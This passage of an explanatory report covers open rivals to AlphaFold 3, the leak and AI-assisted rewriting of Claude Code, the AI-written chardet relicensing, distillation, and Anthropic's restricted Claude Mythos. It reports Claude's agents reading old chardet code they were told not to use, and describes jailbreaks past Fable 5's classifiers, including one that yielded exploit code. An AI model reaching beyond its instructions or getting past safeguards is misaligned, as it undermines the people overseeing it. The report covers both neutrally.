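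| By March 2026 | Protenix-v1 (ByteDance) | Open source | Weights and code | Ahead on many benchmarks, according to its developers |
| April 2026 | Protenix-v2 (ByteDance) | Apache 2.0 | Weights and code | FoldBench antibodies: 67.1%, against 47.9% |
| May 2026 | ESMFold2 (Biohub) | Open source | The model and an atlas of predicted proteins | FoldBench antibodies: 71.1%, against 47.9% |
| July 2026 | OpenDDE (Aureka) | Apache 2.0 | Weights, code and benchmarks; 414,000 GPU-hours | FoldBench antibodies: 76.1%, against 47.9% |

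ByteDance also had an earlier version of Protenix by November 2024. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) credits the dispute over AlphaFold 3 with spurring the development of Boltz-1, which appeared nine days after DeepMind released the weights. By then academics could run AlphaFold 3, but companies still could not.

DeepMind's terms left drug companies, the richest users, no way to comply, which gave them good reason to pay for a competitor to AlphaFold 3. They now help to fund one through OpenFold, which became a consortium. In return they get early access to its models and a vote on research priorities, while the public gets the finished model, the code and the data. Split among 37 contributors, $17 million of computing comes to about $460,000 each, which Understanding AI judges cheaper than licensing a model from a supplier such as Isomorphic.

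The substitutes may not all stay open. The developers of Boltz formed a company in January 2026 and said they would keep their models open source, but pharmaphorum's *Aureka offers open-source AI module for drug discovery* lists a later version, Boltz-2.1, among closed systems. However, a company cannot easily withdraw a version it has already released under a permissive licence. When ByteDance's official download of Protenix-v2 stopped working, the developer of the online collection used a copy that someone else had kept. That collection holds seven rival models, all converted to run in AlphaFold 3's published code, but not AlphaFold 3's weights, which users must request from DeepMind.

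### What the description supplied and what it left out

The paper's pseudocode and supplement gave rivals the program's structure, its training stages and many of the settings. OpenFold followed the published settings when it trained its March 2026 version on 256 high-end chips. Wankowicz and her colleagues had warned that turning the pseudocode into working code would take months, which was about right for the fastest groups. Chai-1 appeared after four months, while OpenFold took 17 months to release a preview and 22 to publish a version that others could train from scratch with the same data.

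Most of the extra work went into data. Experiments have revealed only about 200,000 protein structures, so DeepMind had also trained AlphaFold 3 on tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's most confident predictions, a form of distillation. DeepMind described how it made this dataset but did not publish the data. OpenFold had to gather about 13 million protein sequences, find related sequences for each one, predict each structure twice and keep the more confident result. It also predicted 125,000 RNA structures.

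Mohammed AlQuraishi, the Columbia University biologist who leads OpenFold, estimated that rebuilding the missing data cost about $15 million. If so, the data accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the project's $17 million of computing and cost much more to replace than the missing code.

The description also left out much practical knowledge. AlQuraishi said that the different tasks often compete, so a change that improves predictions for one type of molecule worsens them for another. OpenFold had to find its own balance between the tasks, as AlphaFold 3's developers had done.

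OpenFold's programmers also made mistakes that they could not find from the description. One part of the code was supposed to check whether two pieces of a structure belonged to the same chain by testing whether their chain numbers were equal, but it multiplied the numbers instead. For chains 2 and 3, it produced 6 when the correct result was 0, meaning "no". A program can still run with an error like this, so a team may notice only that its model is a little worse than the original. Connor Leahy had faced similar difficulties with his copy of GPT-2.

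Later teams avoided much of this work. In *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, OpenDDE's developers (Hua, Ma and colleagues, 2026) thank the AlphaFold, Protenix and OpenFold teams for code and, in some cases, training data. They report that training took about 414,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip). At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost around $830,000, roughly a twentieth of OpenFold3's computing bill. The comparison is rough because it leaves out five weeks of data preparation on 80 chips and everything OpenDDE reused. Still, once one group has re-created and published a withheld component, the cost of a substitute, *S*, falls sharply for the next group.

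### Tasks matched early and late

Rivals caught up first on the most common problems. According to Tamarind Bio's *OpenFold3 and The Future of Protein Folding*, by late 2025 programs of this type were about equally accurate on single proteins and most groups of proteins, with AlphaFold 3 slightly ahead. OpenFold3 was already at least as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on RNA. In March 2026 OpenFold reported that its newer version was at least as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on single proteins and proteins bound to RNA. It was slightly less accurate on several other combinations, but most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

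Other models took longer to match AlphaFold 3 at placing ligands. In the same report, AlphaFold 3 was still the best model overall on the Runs N' Poses benchmark, more than a year after DeepMind had released its weights. Some drug developers may still prefer Boltz-2, despite its less accurate structures, because it can also predict how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 was not built to do.

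Antibodies, which recognise viruses and other foreign material, were the hardest. A program can often predict which parts of two proteins touch because the proteins have evolved together. An antibody and its target usually lack this shared history, so the program has less information to use and must try more seeds. OpenFold found that its own model and Protenix-v1 both improved with more seeds, but less than AlphaFold 3 did. In a March 2026 announcement, OpenFold named antibodies a major priority for the year.

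Three open models overtook AlphaFold 3 on antibodies between April and July 2026, about two years after the *Nature* paper. The evidence is stronger than company benchmarks alone because Tamarind Bio ran the models itself. Its staff had expected the claims to beat AlphaFold 3 to fail, as several earlier ones had. On FoldBench, all three models beat AlphaFold 3's published score by at least 19 percentage points.

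On a second test, designed to keep recent structures out of the training data, the advantage was smaller. AlphaFold 3 scored 60.9%, ESMFold2 65.5% and the general version of OpenDDE 64.5%. A version of OpenDDE specialised for antibodies scored 68.2%, while Protenix-v2 fell below AlphaFold 3, at 58.2%.

Tamarind earns money by hosting open models, so it has some financial interest in the results. It also took AlphaFold 3's scores from earlier publications rather than rerunning the program. Accuracy rises with the number of seeds, so differences in how testers ran the models could explain part of a small gap, though probably not the large one on FoldBench. The results support the conclusion that open models have caught up with AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, but they do not show that any single open model is better at everything.

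Larger models seem to explain part of the improvement. Hua and colleagues made a central part of AlphaFold 3's design three times as wide, which increased the computing needed for that part about ninefold. They also found that more computing had not fixed the way OpenDDE ranks its predictions. With hundreds of seeds, it produced at least one successful prediction for over 90% of the FoldBench antibody targets, but it often ranked a worse one first. A scientist who doesn't know the true structure cannot tell which prediction to trust. The developers describe OpenDDE as a preview not yet ready for production use (OpenDDE, 2026).

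### IsoDDE: results without a method

By the time open models overtook AlphaFold 3, Isomorphic already had a newer system. On 10 February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that it keeps entirely to itself. The 27-page technical report gives test results but very little about how the system works, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, called its models "profoundly different" from other efforts and said the company had no plans to explain them.

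Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026) reports that IsoDDE was right 50% of the time on the hardest ligands in Runs N' Poses, more than 26 percentage points above AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic Labs also says that IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many high-quality antibody predictions as AlphaFold 3, and that it predicts how tightly drugs bind more accurately than slow physics-based methods. These are the company's own measurements, and no outsider can run IsoDDE to check them. The company has also said it builds different versions for different partners.

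Outsiders also can't tell where the improvement came from. Diego del Alamo, a biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures, and nobody outside knew how much these had helped. Gabriele Corso, one of Boltz-2's developers, doubted that private data was essential, because his team was still making progress with public data. AlQuraishi was most impressed by the results on unfamiliar ligands, and suspected that Isomorphic had done "something pretty novel".

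Withholding the method, rather than only the code, gave IsoDDE little extra protection on antibodies. IsoDDE succeeded on about 76% of FoldBench's antibody cases, according to Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to 'solve all disease'*. OpenDDE appeared less than five months after IsoDDE's announcement and scored 76.1% in Tamarind's test, although its own developers reported 70.0% on their version of the benchmark. Hua and colleagues describe OpenDDE as reaching IsoDDE's level, but their comparison of models by size still shows a gap.

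The rivals did this by improving AlphaFold 3's method, which they already had, with larger models and more data. They did not need Isomorphic's method. Some of them presumably started before February, so their work took longer than five months. The announcement may even have helped them by showing how much improvement was possible.

Secrecy seems to have preserved more of an advantage on ligands. OpenDDE's developers do not claim to have optimised it for drug molecules, and found that success with proteins was a poor predictor of success with ligands. None of the tests described here shows an open model matching IsoDDE on the hardest cases. Deep Origin (2026), a competitor, says its program reached comparable accuracy in 2025 by combining machine learning with physics, but this is the company's claim about its own product, and it did not release an open model alongside the claim.

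A secret method therefore gives the most protection when it contains a new idea that rivals can't replace with more computing. Withholding only the code protected AlphaFold 3's lead for a few months on common tasks and about two years on the hardest. Investors appear to value the greater secrecy around IsoDDE, since Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised another $5 billion in November and said it would continue to develop the system as proprietary.

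Isomorphic presented its IsoDDE results on its website, as critics of AlphaFold 3 had recommended. Wankowicz and colleagues had written that the amount of detail in the *Nature* paper suited an announcement on a company's website. This time, no journal had to vouch for claims that reviewers could not test. But scientists also received no pseudocode for IsoDDE, and the open models would have been much harder to build without AlphaFold 3's pseudocode.

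## Claude Code: secret source code leaked and rewritten by AI

OpenFold took 22 months to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from a published description. In March 2026, two programmers used AI coding tools to rewrite existing software much faster. One worked from a company's leaked source code, and the other rewrote an open-source library he had maintained for years.

The leaked software was Claude Code, which Anthropic sells to programmers. A user types a request, such as fixing a bug, and the tool sends it to one of Anthropic's Claude models along with instructions and relevant files. The model replies with an action, such as editing a file or running a test. The tool carries out the action and sends the result back to the model, and this repeats until the task is finished. Programmers call the software around the model a harness. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s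 source code*, writes that at least some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness rather than the model. The harness also contains guardrails on what the model does.

The harness is product code, and Anthropic kept its source secret. The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model.

### A packaging mistake

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, a site where developers share software. Companies usually ship programs in a compressed form that computers can run but people can hardly read. This package also contained a source map, a file programmers use to trace compressed code back to the original when debugging. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's own cloud storage. Security researcher Chaofan Shou quickly noticed it. The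 archive held about 512,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files, and within hours people had copied it across GitHub.

Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak exposed no customer data or passwords. The company had made a similar mistake in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its source code.

Competitors could now see how the tool selects and arranges the information it gives the model, which outsiders had only partly worked out. They could also see dozens of features that Anthropic had apparently finished but not released. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal systems might help skilled attackers get around its safeguards.

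### Takedown notices

Anthropic asked GitHub to remove the copies under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law Meta used for its notices over Llama. A copy that stays linked to the original project on GitHub is called a fork. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the network had more than 100 forks and that Anthropic claimed most of them infringed as much as the original. GitHub therefore disabled the whole network of over 8,100 repositories.

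Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, explains that many of the repositories taken down were legitimate forks of one that Anthropic itself had made public. Within hours Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the others. The 8,100 in the title is better read as a count of repositories than of notices, since one notice can cover a whole network of forks. Jenkins cites GitHub's figures for 2025, when 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice.

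The narrower request dealt with direct copies on GitHub. It could not reach copies in private channels or on decentralised platforms outside the United States, and it did not cover a new program based on the leaked one.

### The overnight rewrite

Sigrid Jin, a Korean programmer and heavy user of Claude Code, published such a program the same day. Jin writes in the project's early documentation, *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), that he woke at 4 a.m. to news of the leak. His girlfriend worried that Anthropic might sue him for having the code on his computer, so he rewrote the core features in the programming language Python and published them before sunrise. He did this by directing a team of AI agents running on Codex, a rival coding tool from OpenAI. The project, claw-code, received 50,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in two hours and more than 100,000 within a day.

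Some accounts exaggerate what Jin had made by morning. The legal writer Evren says he rewrote "the entire thing", and the lawyers Gregg and Koustenis (2026), in *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission*, also describe 512,000 lines as rewritten. Jin's documentation called the Python version "not yet a complete one-to-one replacement" and said it had fewer working parts than the original. According to Claw Code's *Python Parity Tracker*, even a later, larger version of the Python code makes no real calls to a model and runs no real tools. It simulates a coding assistant, using lists of the original's commands and tools, and tracks which ones the project has rebuilt.

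The working program came later and was written in a different language, Rust. On 3 April, Jobdori's *add AskUserQuestion + Task tool specs and stubs* (2026) raised the number of defined tools from 21 to 28, compared with 40 in Claude Code. The seven new ones were placeholders that returned a formatted reply without doing the task. Later documentation, UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, describes the Rust program as the main version and explains how to build and run it. The repository was still active on 11 June, when GHTrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026) counted 193,624 stars. Stars measure attention and are weak evidence of how many people use a program or how well it works.

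An AI tool produced a partial sketch overnight. A usable program took longer, but it was still quick work for a re-creation of a major commercial product. As of 8 April, Gregg and Koustenis knew of no lawsuit over claw-code, and Jenkins found it still online at the end of the month.

### How a clean-room rewrite works

Jin called claw-code a clean-room rewrite, a term with a fairly definite meaning among software lawyers. Copyright protects how a programmer expresses an idea in code, but not the function the code performs. To win a copyright case in the United States, an owner has to prove that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected parts.

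A clean room produces evidence against both claims. One team studies the original program and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the specification alone. For a coding tool, the specification might say that the program must ask the user before deleting a file. The second team would decide for itself how to organise the code for this. Phoenix Technologies used this method in 1984 to clone the built-in software that starts IBM's personal computer.

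The leading case is *Computer Associates v. Altai*, from 1992. An Altai employee had copied a competitor's code into one of Altai's products. Altai locked the code away, excluded the employee, and had programmers who had never worked on that version write a new one. A federal appeals court found that the new version did not infringe. Under the test from that case, a court first sets aside ideas, standard techniques and anything the task dictates, and then compares what is left.

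The law does not require a clean room, but using one is a good way to prove independent work. The law firm Reed Smith notes that a clean room used to need two teams, legal supervision and months or years of engineering, which usually cost more than accepting the owner's licence terms, so the expense protected owners almost as much as the law did.

Claw-code had no such separation. Gregg and Koustenis point out that the AI received the leaked source as input, so it doesn't matter whether Jin personally read every line. Jin also writes that he studied the leaked code and that his repository originally contained it. Translating a program into another language doesn't rule out copyright infringement, because courts also compare structure and organisation. Claw-code's developers cite independent audits that found no Anthropic code in it, but Jenkins considers the claim legally untested without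 a direct comparison.

None of this proves infringement. A list of commands, for instance, may be too functional for copyright to protect. But a programmer who gives an AI the original code can no longer show that the new code's author never saw the original, which is the main benefit of a clean room.

### Chardet: a rewrite that changed the licence

A dispute over chardet earlier that month tested a more careful version of the method. Chardet is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a file uses, so that other programs can display its text correctly. It gets more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a copyleft licence that kept chardet out of Python's standard library, the set of tools that comes with the language.

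Dan Blanchard, the maintainer since 2012, wanted a looser licence and a faster program. In early March 2026 he released version 7 under the permissive MIT licence. He had rewritten the program with Claude in five days, and he estimates the work would have taken him months working alone. Blanchard wrote the requirements, started from an empty repository and told Claude not to use the old code. The new version was about 41 times as fast as the old one, and more accurate.

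Pilgrim, who had left the public internet in 2011, reappeared within days to object. Willison (2026) reproduces his complaint in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*. Pilgrim argued that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because they had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code" and so had not worked in a clean room, and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

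Blanchard agreed that he had not used a true clean room. He replied that a clean room is only a means of ensuring that new code does not derive from old code, and that he could measure the result directly. He used JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names. It reports the average similarity of two programs and a maximum similarity, which is the overlap as a share of the smaller program.

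| Versions of chardet compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 and 5.2 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2 and 6.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0 and 7.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The average can mislead. Version 6 kept the old detection code but added so much other material that its average fell to 3.3%, while its maximum stayed at 80%. The maximum is therefore more informative, and for version 7 it is 1.30%. That overlap consists of three fragments, including routine lines that load other files.

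Even a low maximum score doesn't prove that a program is independent. Corbet (2026) observes in *The relicensing of chardet* that a Lisp translation of chardet would also score low, yet most people would say it derived from the original. The program's design gives Blanchard a better argument, since a mere translation would have kept the old structure. Older versions ran many detectors side by side, each with its own score, while version 7 passes the text through 12 stages that either choose an encoding or eliminate candidates.

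Blanchard also published logs of what Claude had read. On the first day he blocked its attempts to open the old code. Later he directed it to a few old files that were wholly or mostly his own work, for information such as which encodings belong to which languages. Two days after Claude finished the detection engine, its agents were working on compatibility with older versions and read a 567-line file from version 6 without being asked. Blanchard had written 510 of those lines.

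Claude had also learned about chardet in training. When Blanchard asked it to describe the old program from memory, it explained the design in detail, though with some mistakes. An AI trained on most public code can hardly serve as a clean team for any well-known open-source program. Jin could more easily have done a clean rewrite of Anthropic's secret harness by using one AI to write a specification and another, with no access to the leak, to write the code.

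Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, answered Pilgrim's objection later in March. He saw no basis for concluding that version 7 had to stay under the LGPL. Nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material from earlier versions in the new code, or offered another workable theory of how it broke the licence. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Heather Meeker thinks Fontana is probably right about the copyright. She adds that much of the anger concerned what open-source developers expect of one another. Blanchard had kept the name chardet, so his rewrite replaced the original for everyone who updated. Corbet thinks the same program under a new name would have bothered far fewer people.

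Fontana's argument is persuasive for chardet, where the new design is public and anyone can check it for material from the old version. It would be less persuasive for claw-code, whose developers measured their progress by how closely they matched the original.

The dispute also matters for ethical licences, because the LGPL's duty to share later versions on the same terms is a condition attached to code, as a ban on surveillance would be. If someone can lawfully avoid the LGPL's condition by producing an equivalent program with an AI tool in a week, they can avoid an ethical condition the same way. Ethical terms would then mainly bind people who don't object to them enough to do that work.

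### Who owns code that an AI wrote

The rule that copyright requires a human author casts doubt on copyright in AI-written code, as it does for model weights. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a machine, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. As Evren notes, this left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. That reading is more cautious and more accurate than the law firm Knobbe Martens's claim that the Court's decision essentially applies the rule nationwide. The case also involved a picture rather than software, and Thaler claimed no creative part in making it.

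Courts have not yet decided how much human direction is enough for copyright. In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, an artist who had used more than 600 prompts to make an image sued the Copyright Office for refusing to register it. The case was still pending in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement* (2026). Copyright can also cover only part of a work. The Copyright Office registered the human-written text of the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn* but not its AI-generated images. By analogy, Evren thinks programmers probably have copyright in the parts of a program they substantially redesigned, but probably not in AI-generated code they accepted unchanged.

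This puts Anthropic in an awkward position, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and the tool's lead engineer has said that Claude wrote all of his recent contributions. Anthropic could answer that its engineers chose the design and rejected poor versions. It has not needed to, because GitHub acted on its notices without a court deciding who owned the code. If a court found most of the code unprotected, copyright would not prevent a competitor from copying those parts word for word, and the competitor would not need a clean room.

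People who rewrite programs with AI may also hold less copyright in the result than they think. Blanchard later moved chardet from the MIT licence to 0BSD, which imposes almost no conditions on users, so it hardly matters whether he holds a copyright in the new code. It would matter more to a developer who wanted to attach ethical conditions to AI-written code. Without copyright, those conditions would bind only people who had agreed to them, as with BLOOM's weights.

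### What trade-secret law adds

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner must show that someone misappropriated the information, but not that two programs look alike. In *Altai*, the appeals court cleared the rewritten program of copyright infringement but sent the trade-secret claims back to the lower court. A company that learned from the leak how Claude Code arranges information for its model could therefore face a trade-secret claim even if it wrote all of its product's code itself.

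Gregg and Koustenis say such a claim would depend on how well Anthropic had protected the code and how quickly it acted after the leak. Anthropic acted within hours, but it had published the code itself, 13 months after a similar accident, and a defendant would certainly bring that up. Reed Smith mentions acquiring a secret by "improper means" as grounds for a claim, but downloading a file from a company's public release is a weak example. The claim would be much stronger against an employee who had stolen the same files.

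Trade-secret law could not have helped Pilgrim, since chardet's source was public. The law gives developers a reason to withhold code entirely rather than publish it with conditions, but a single mistake can destroy the secrecy its protection depends on.

### Distillation: copying abilities without code

A competitor can use distillation to imitate an AI system without seeing its code. The competitor sends many questions to the system, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. If the questions are varied enough, the student also improves on questions the competitor never asked the teacher. DeepMind used distillation on its own systems when it trained AlphaFold 3 on predictions from AlphaFold 2.

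To distil a coding assistant, a competitor would give it programming tasks and record each action it takes, such as opening a file, running a test or correcting an error. The competitor would then train its own model to predict the next action. The recorded actions contain no direct information about the assistant's harness, but they reflect some of the skill that the assistant's harness and model produce together.

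The answers can be cheap. In a made-up example, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, would cost $10,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading model. Distillation costs more than the answers alone, because the competitor also needs a capable model to start from, chips to train it on, and well-chosen questions. The choice of questions matters because a student model trained on coding tasks won't necessarily acquire the teacher's knowledge of chemistry.

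Anthropic was already concerned about distillation before the leak. A few months earlier, Jenkins had reported on the alleged use of distillation to steal Claude Code's abilities. Heise online's *Claude Code Leak* also mentions the allegation.

Companies that sell access to chatbots commonly ban customers from using outputs to build competing products, much as DeepMind does for AlphaFold 3's predictions. These bans rest mainly on contract, so they have the same enforcement problems as BLOOM's licence.

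A developer that hosts its model can also look for and close accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions. But each question may look like an ordinary customer's, and a competitor can spread its questions over many accounts. The developer can reveal less, for example by returning a final answer without the model's intermediate reasoning, but honest customers then lose information that might have helped them check the answer. It still has to provide the answers themselves, because they are the product it sells.

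### What remains expensive

Cheap AI labour reduces *S*, the cost of the best substitute, for any component that consists mainly of code, and reduces it most when a programmer can test the copy against the original. Blanchard could check Claude's code immediately by using old versions of chardet and a large collection of test files. Willison quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who wonders what will happen to software now that people can rebuild it "from test suites alone". Keeping source code secret usually doesn't stop customers from seeing what the program does.

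AI tools are much less able to replace computing power and data. With the tools of 2026, OpenFold's programmers might have written their training code in weeks, but they would still have had to rebuild the missing data, which accounted for most of their costs. A coding agent can write the program that produces such data, but someone still has to pay for the chips that run it.

**Unpublished methods** are also harder to replace. Jin's AI had a complete program to work from, and Blanchard's had a detailed specification. Isomorphic has published neither for IsoDDE, so a competitor would have to discover a method that works equally well. AI can speed up that search by running more experiments, but the competitor wouldn't know in advance how many it would need.

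Claw-code still needs an AI model, which Jin could not rewrite, so its users must supply a key to one from Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider. Those who choose Claude remain subject to Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic can still revoke their access. But a customer who loses access to Claude can keep using claw-code with a competitor's model. Keeping the product code secret had made leaving Anthropic a little harder. Now that the code has leaked, Anthropic's leverage over how customers behave depends more on having a better model than its competitors.

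## Claude Mythos: a model offered only to vetted organisations

On 7 April 2026, a week after the Claude Code leak, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software security flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave hosted access to about 50 organisations rather than to the public, so that these organisations could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers discovered them. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing.

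### Why Anthropic withheld the model

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

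The maintainers had already patched these flaws. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document that doesn't reveal the document's contents. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had them in April. This was much firmer evidence of danger than OpenAI had offered for GPT-2.

A tool that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them, but it also helps attackers, who can exploit a flaw until everyone has installed the repair. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, both sides would have started searching on the same day, and the defenders would have needed longer to finish their work. Anthropic also thought that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to stop the public from misusing such a model.

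In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without protection against misuse. The restriction could therefore only delay wider access to such abilities. Some outsiders thought the delay was worthwhile, including Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

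### The partners and their terms

Eleven large organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and run penetration tests (simulated attacks on a system). Partners would share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

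Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The burden of complying, *C*, was low for these partners, because a company that wants to secure its own software gives up very little by promising to use the model for defence.

On 2 June Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*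 (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received the model.

Anthropic's decisions about who could use Mythos drew questions. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* notes that Anthropic had not published a full list of partners, and that the list reportedly left out CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. Axios reported that a bipartisan group of 32 House members later called for wider access to Mythos and a rival OpenAI model for defensive use.

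A small group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

Every partner, cloud provider and contractor that can reach a model is another place where access can leak, so the formula for LLaMA, 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, also applies to hosted models. Partners could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic or three large cloud companies. One was Amazon, as AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

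Anthropic can cut off intruders, which Meta could not do after the LLaMA leak. But Anthropic has to notice them first, and Bloomberg's source said the group had been using the model regularly since gaining access. When a developer relies on intermediaries, its chance of detecting a breach, *p*, depends partly on how carefully those intermediaries control their own accounts.

### More flaws than people could fix

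Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Anthropic did not give the total number of the 10,000 flaws that the partners had fixed, and it withheld most details to avoid helping attackers.

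Anthropic published more about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Open-source flaws as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All flaws, by the model's estimate | 23,019 |
| High or critical severity, by the model's estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that experts had checked | 1,752 |
| Flaws that the experts found to be real | 1,587 |
| Flaws that the experts rated high or critical | 1,094 |
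| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Outside security firms did most of the checking. Of the flaws checked, they and Anthropic found 90.6% to be real but rated only 62.4% as high or critical in severity. At that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic reported some of the 530 flaws unchecked, because maintainers had asked to receive them that way.

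Maintainers had patched only about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic explained that many reports were recent and that some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. But a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 patches for 1,596 reports of flaws of every severity, or 6%. It also calculates that maintainers had fixed less than 1% of everything the project found, but this treats the open-source reports as part of the partners' 10,000, whereas Anthropic counts the two separately. Companies can usually repair their own code faster than open-source maintainers can. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws.

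Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Until then, a list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to a thief. The restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders time, but a shortage of people to check and repair code limited how much they could do with that time.

### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic began selling a model of this class to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which lacked the safeguards against cyberattacks. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

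Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they covered most questions about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would often have got the older model.

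Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days, including that of business customers. It promised to log every time staff looked at the data and not to train models on it. When an attack is spread over many conversations, a single request may look harmless, but Anthropic can look for the pattern in the stored records. The policy therefore raises *p*, but it gives customers less confidentiality.

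An attacker who wanted to use Mythos Preview had to get into an approved organisation's account. Every Fable 5 customer could already talk to the capable model, so Anthropic relied on safeguards to keep its offensive skills out of reach. A jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past these safeguards, could give an ordinary customer some of what Anthropic reserved for its partners. Outside testers searched for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would work for almost any request, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

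### The US order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described the order as an export control directive that covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models online.

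A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the letter. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The concern apparently came from a report by researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the rival Kimi K2.7. It argued that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, and that a government that recalled models over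 narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases.

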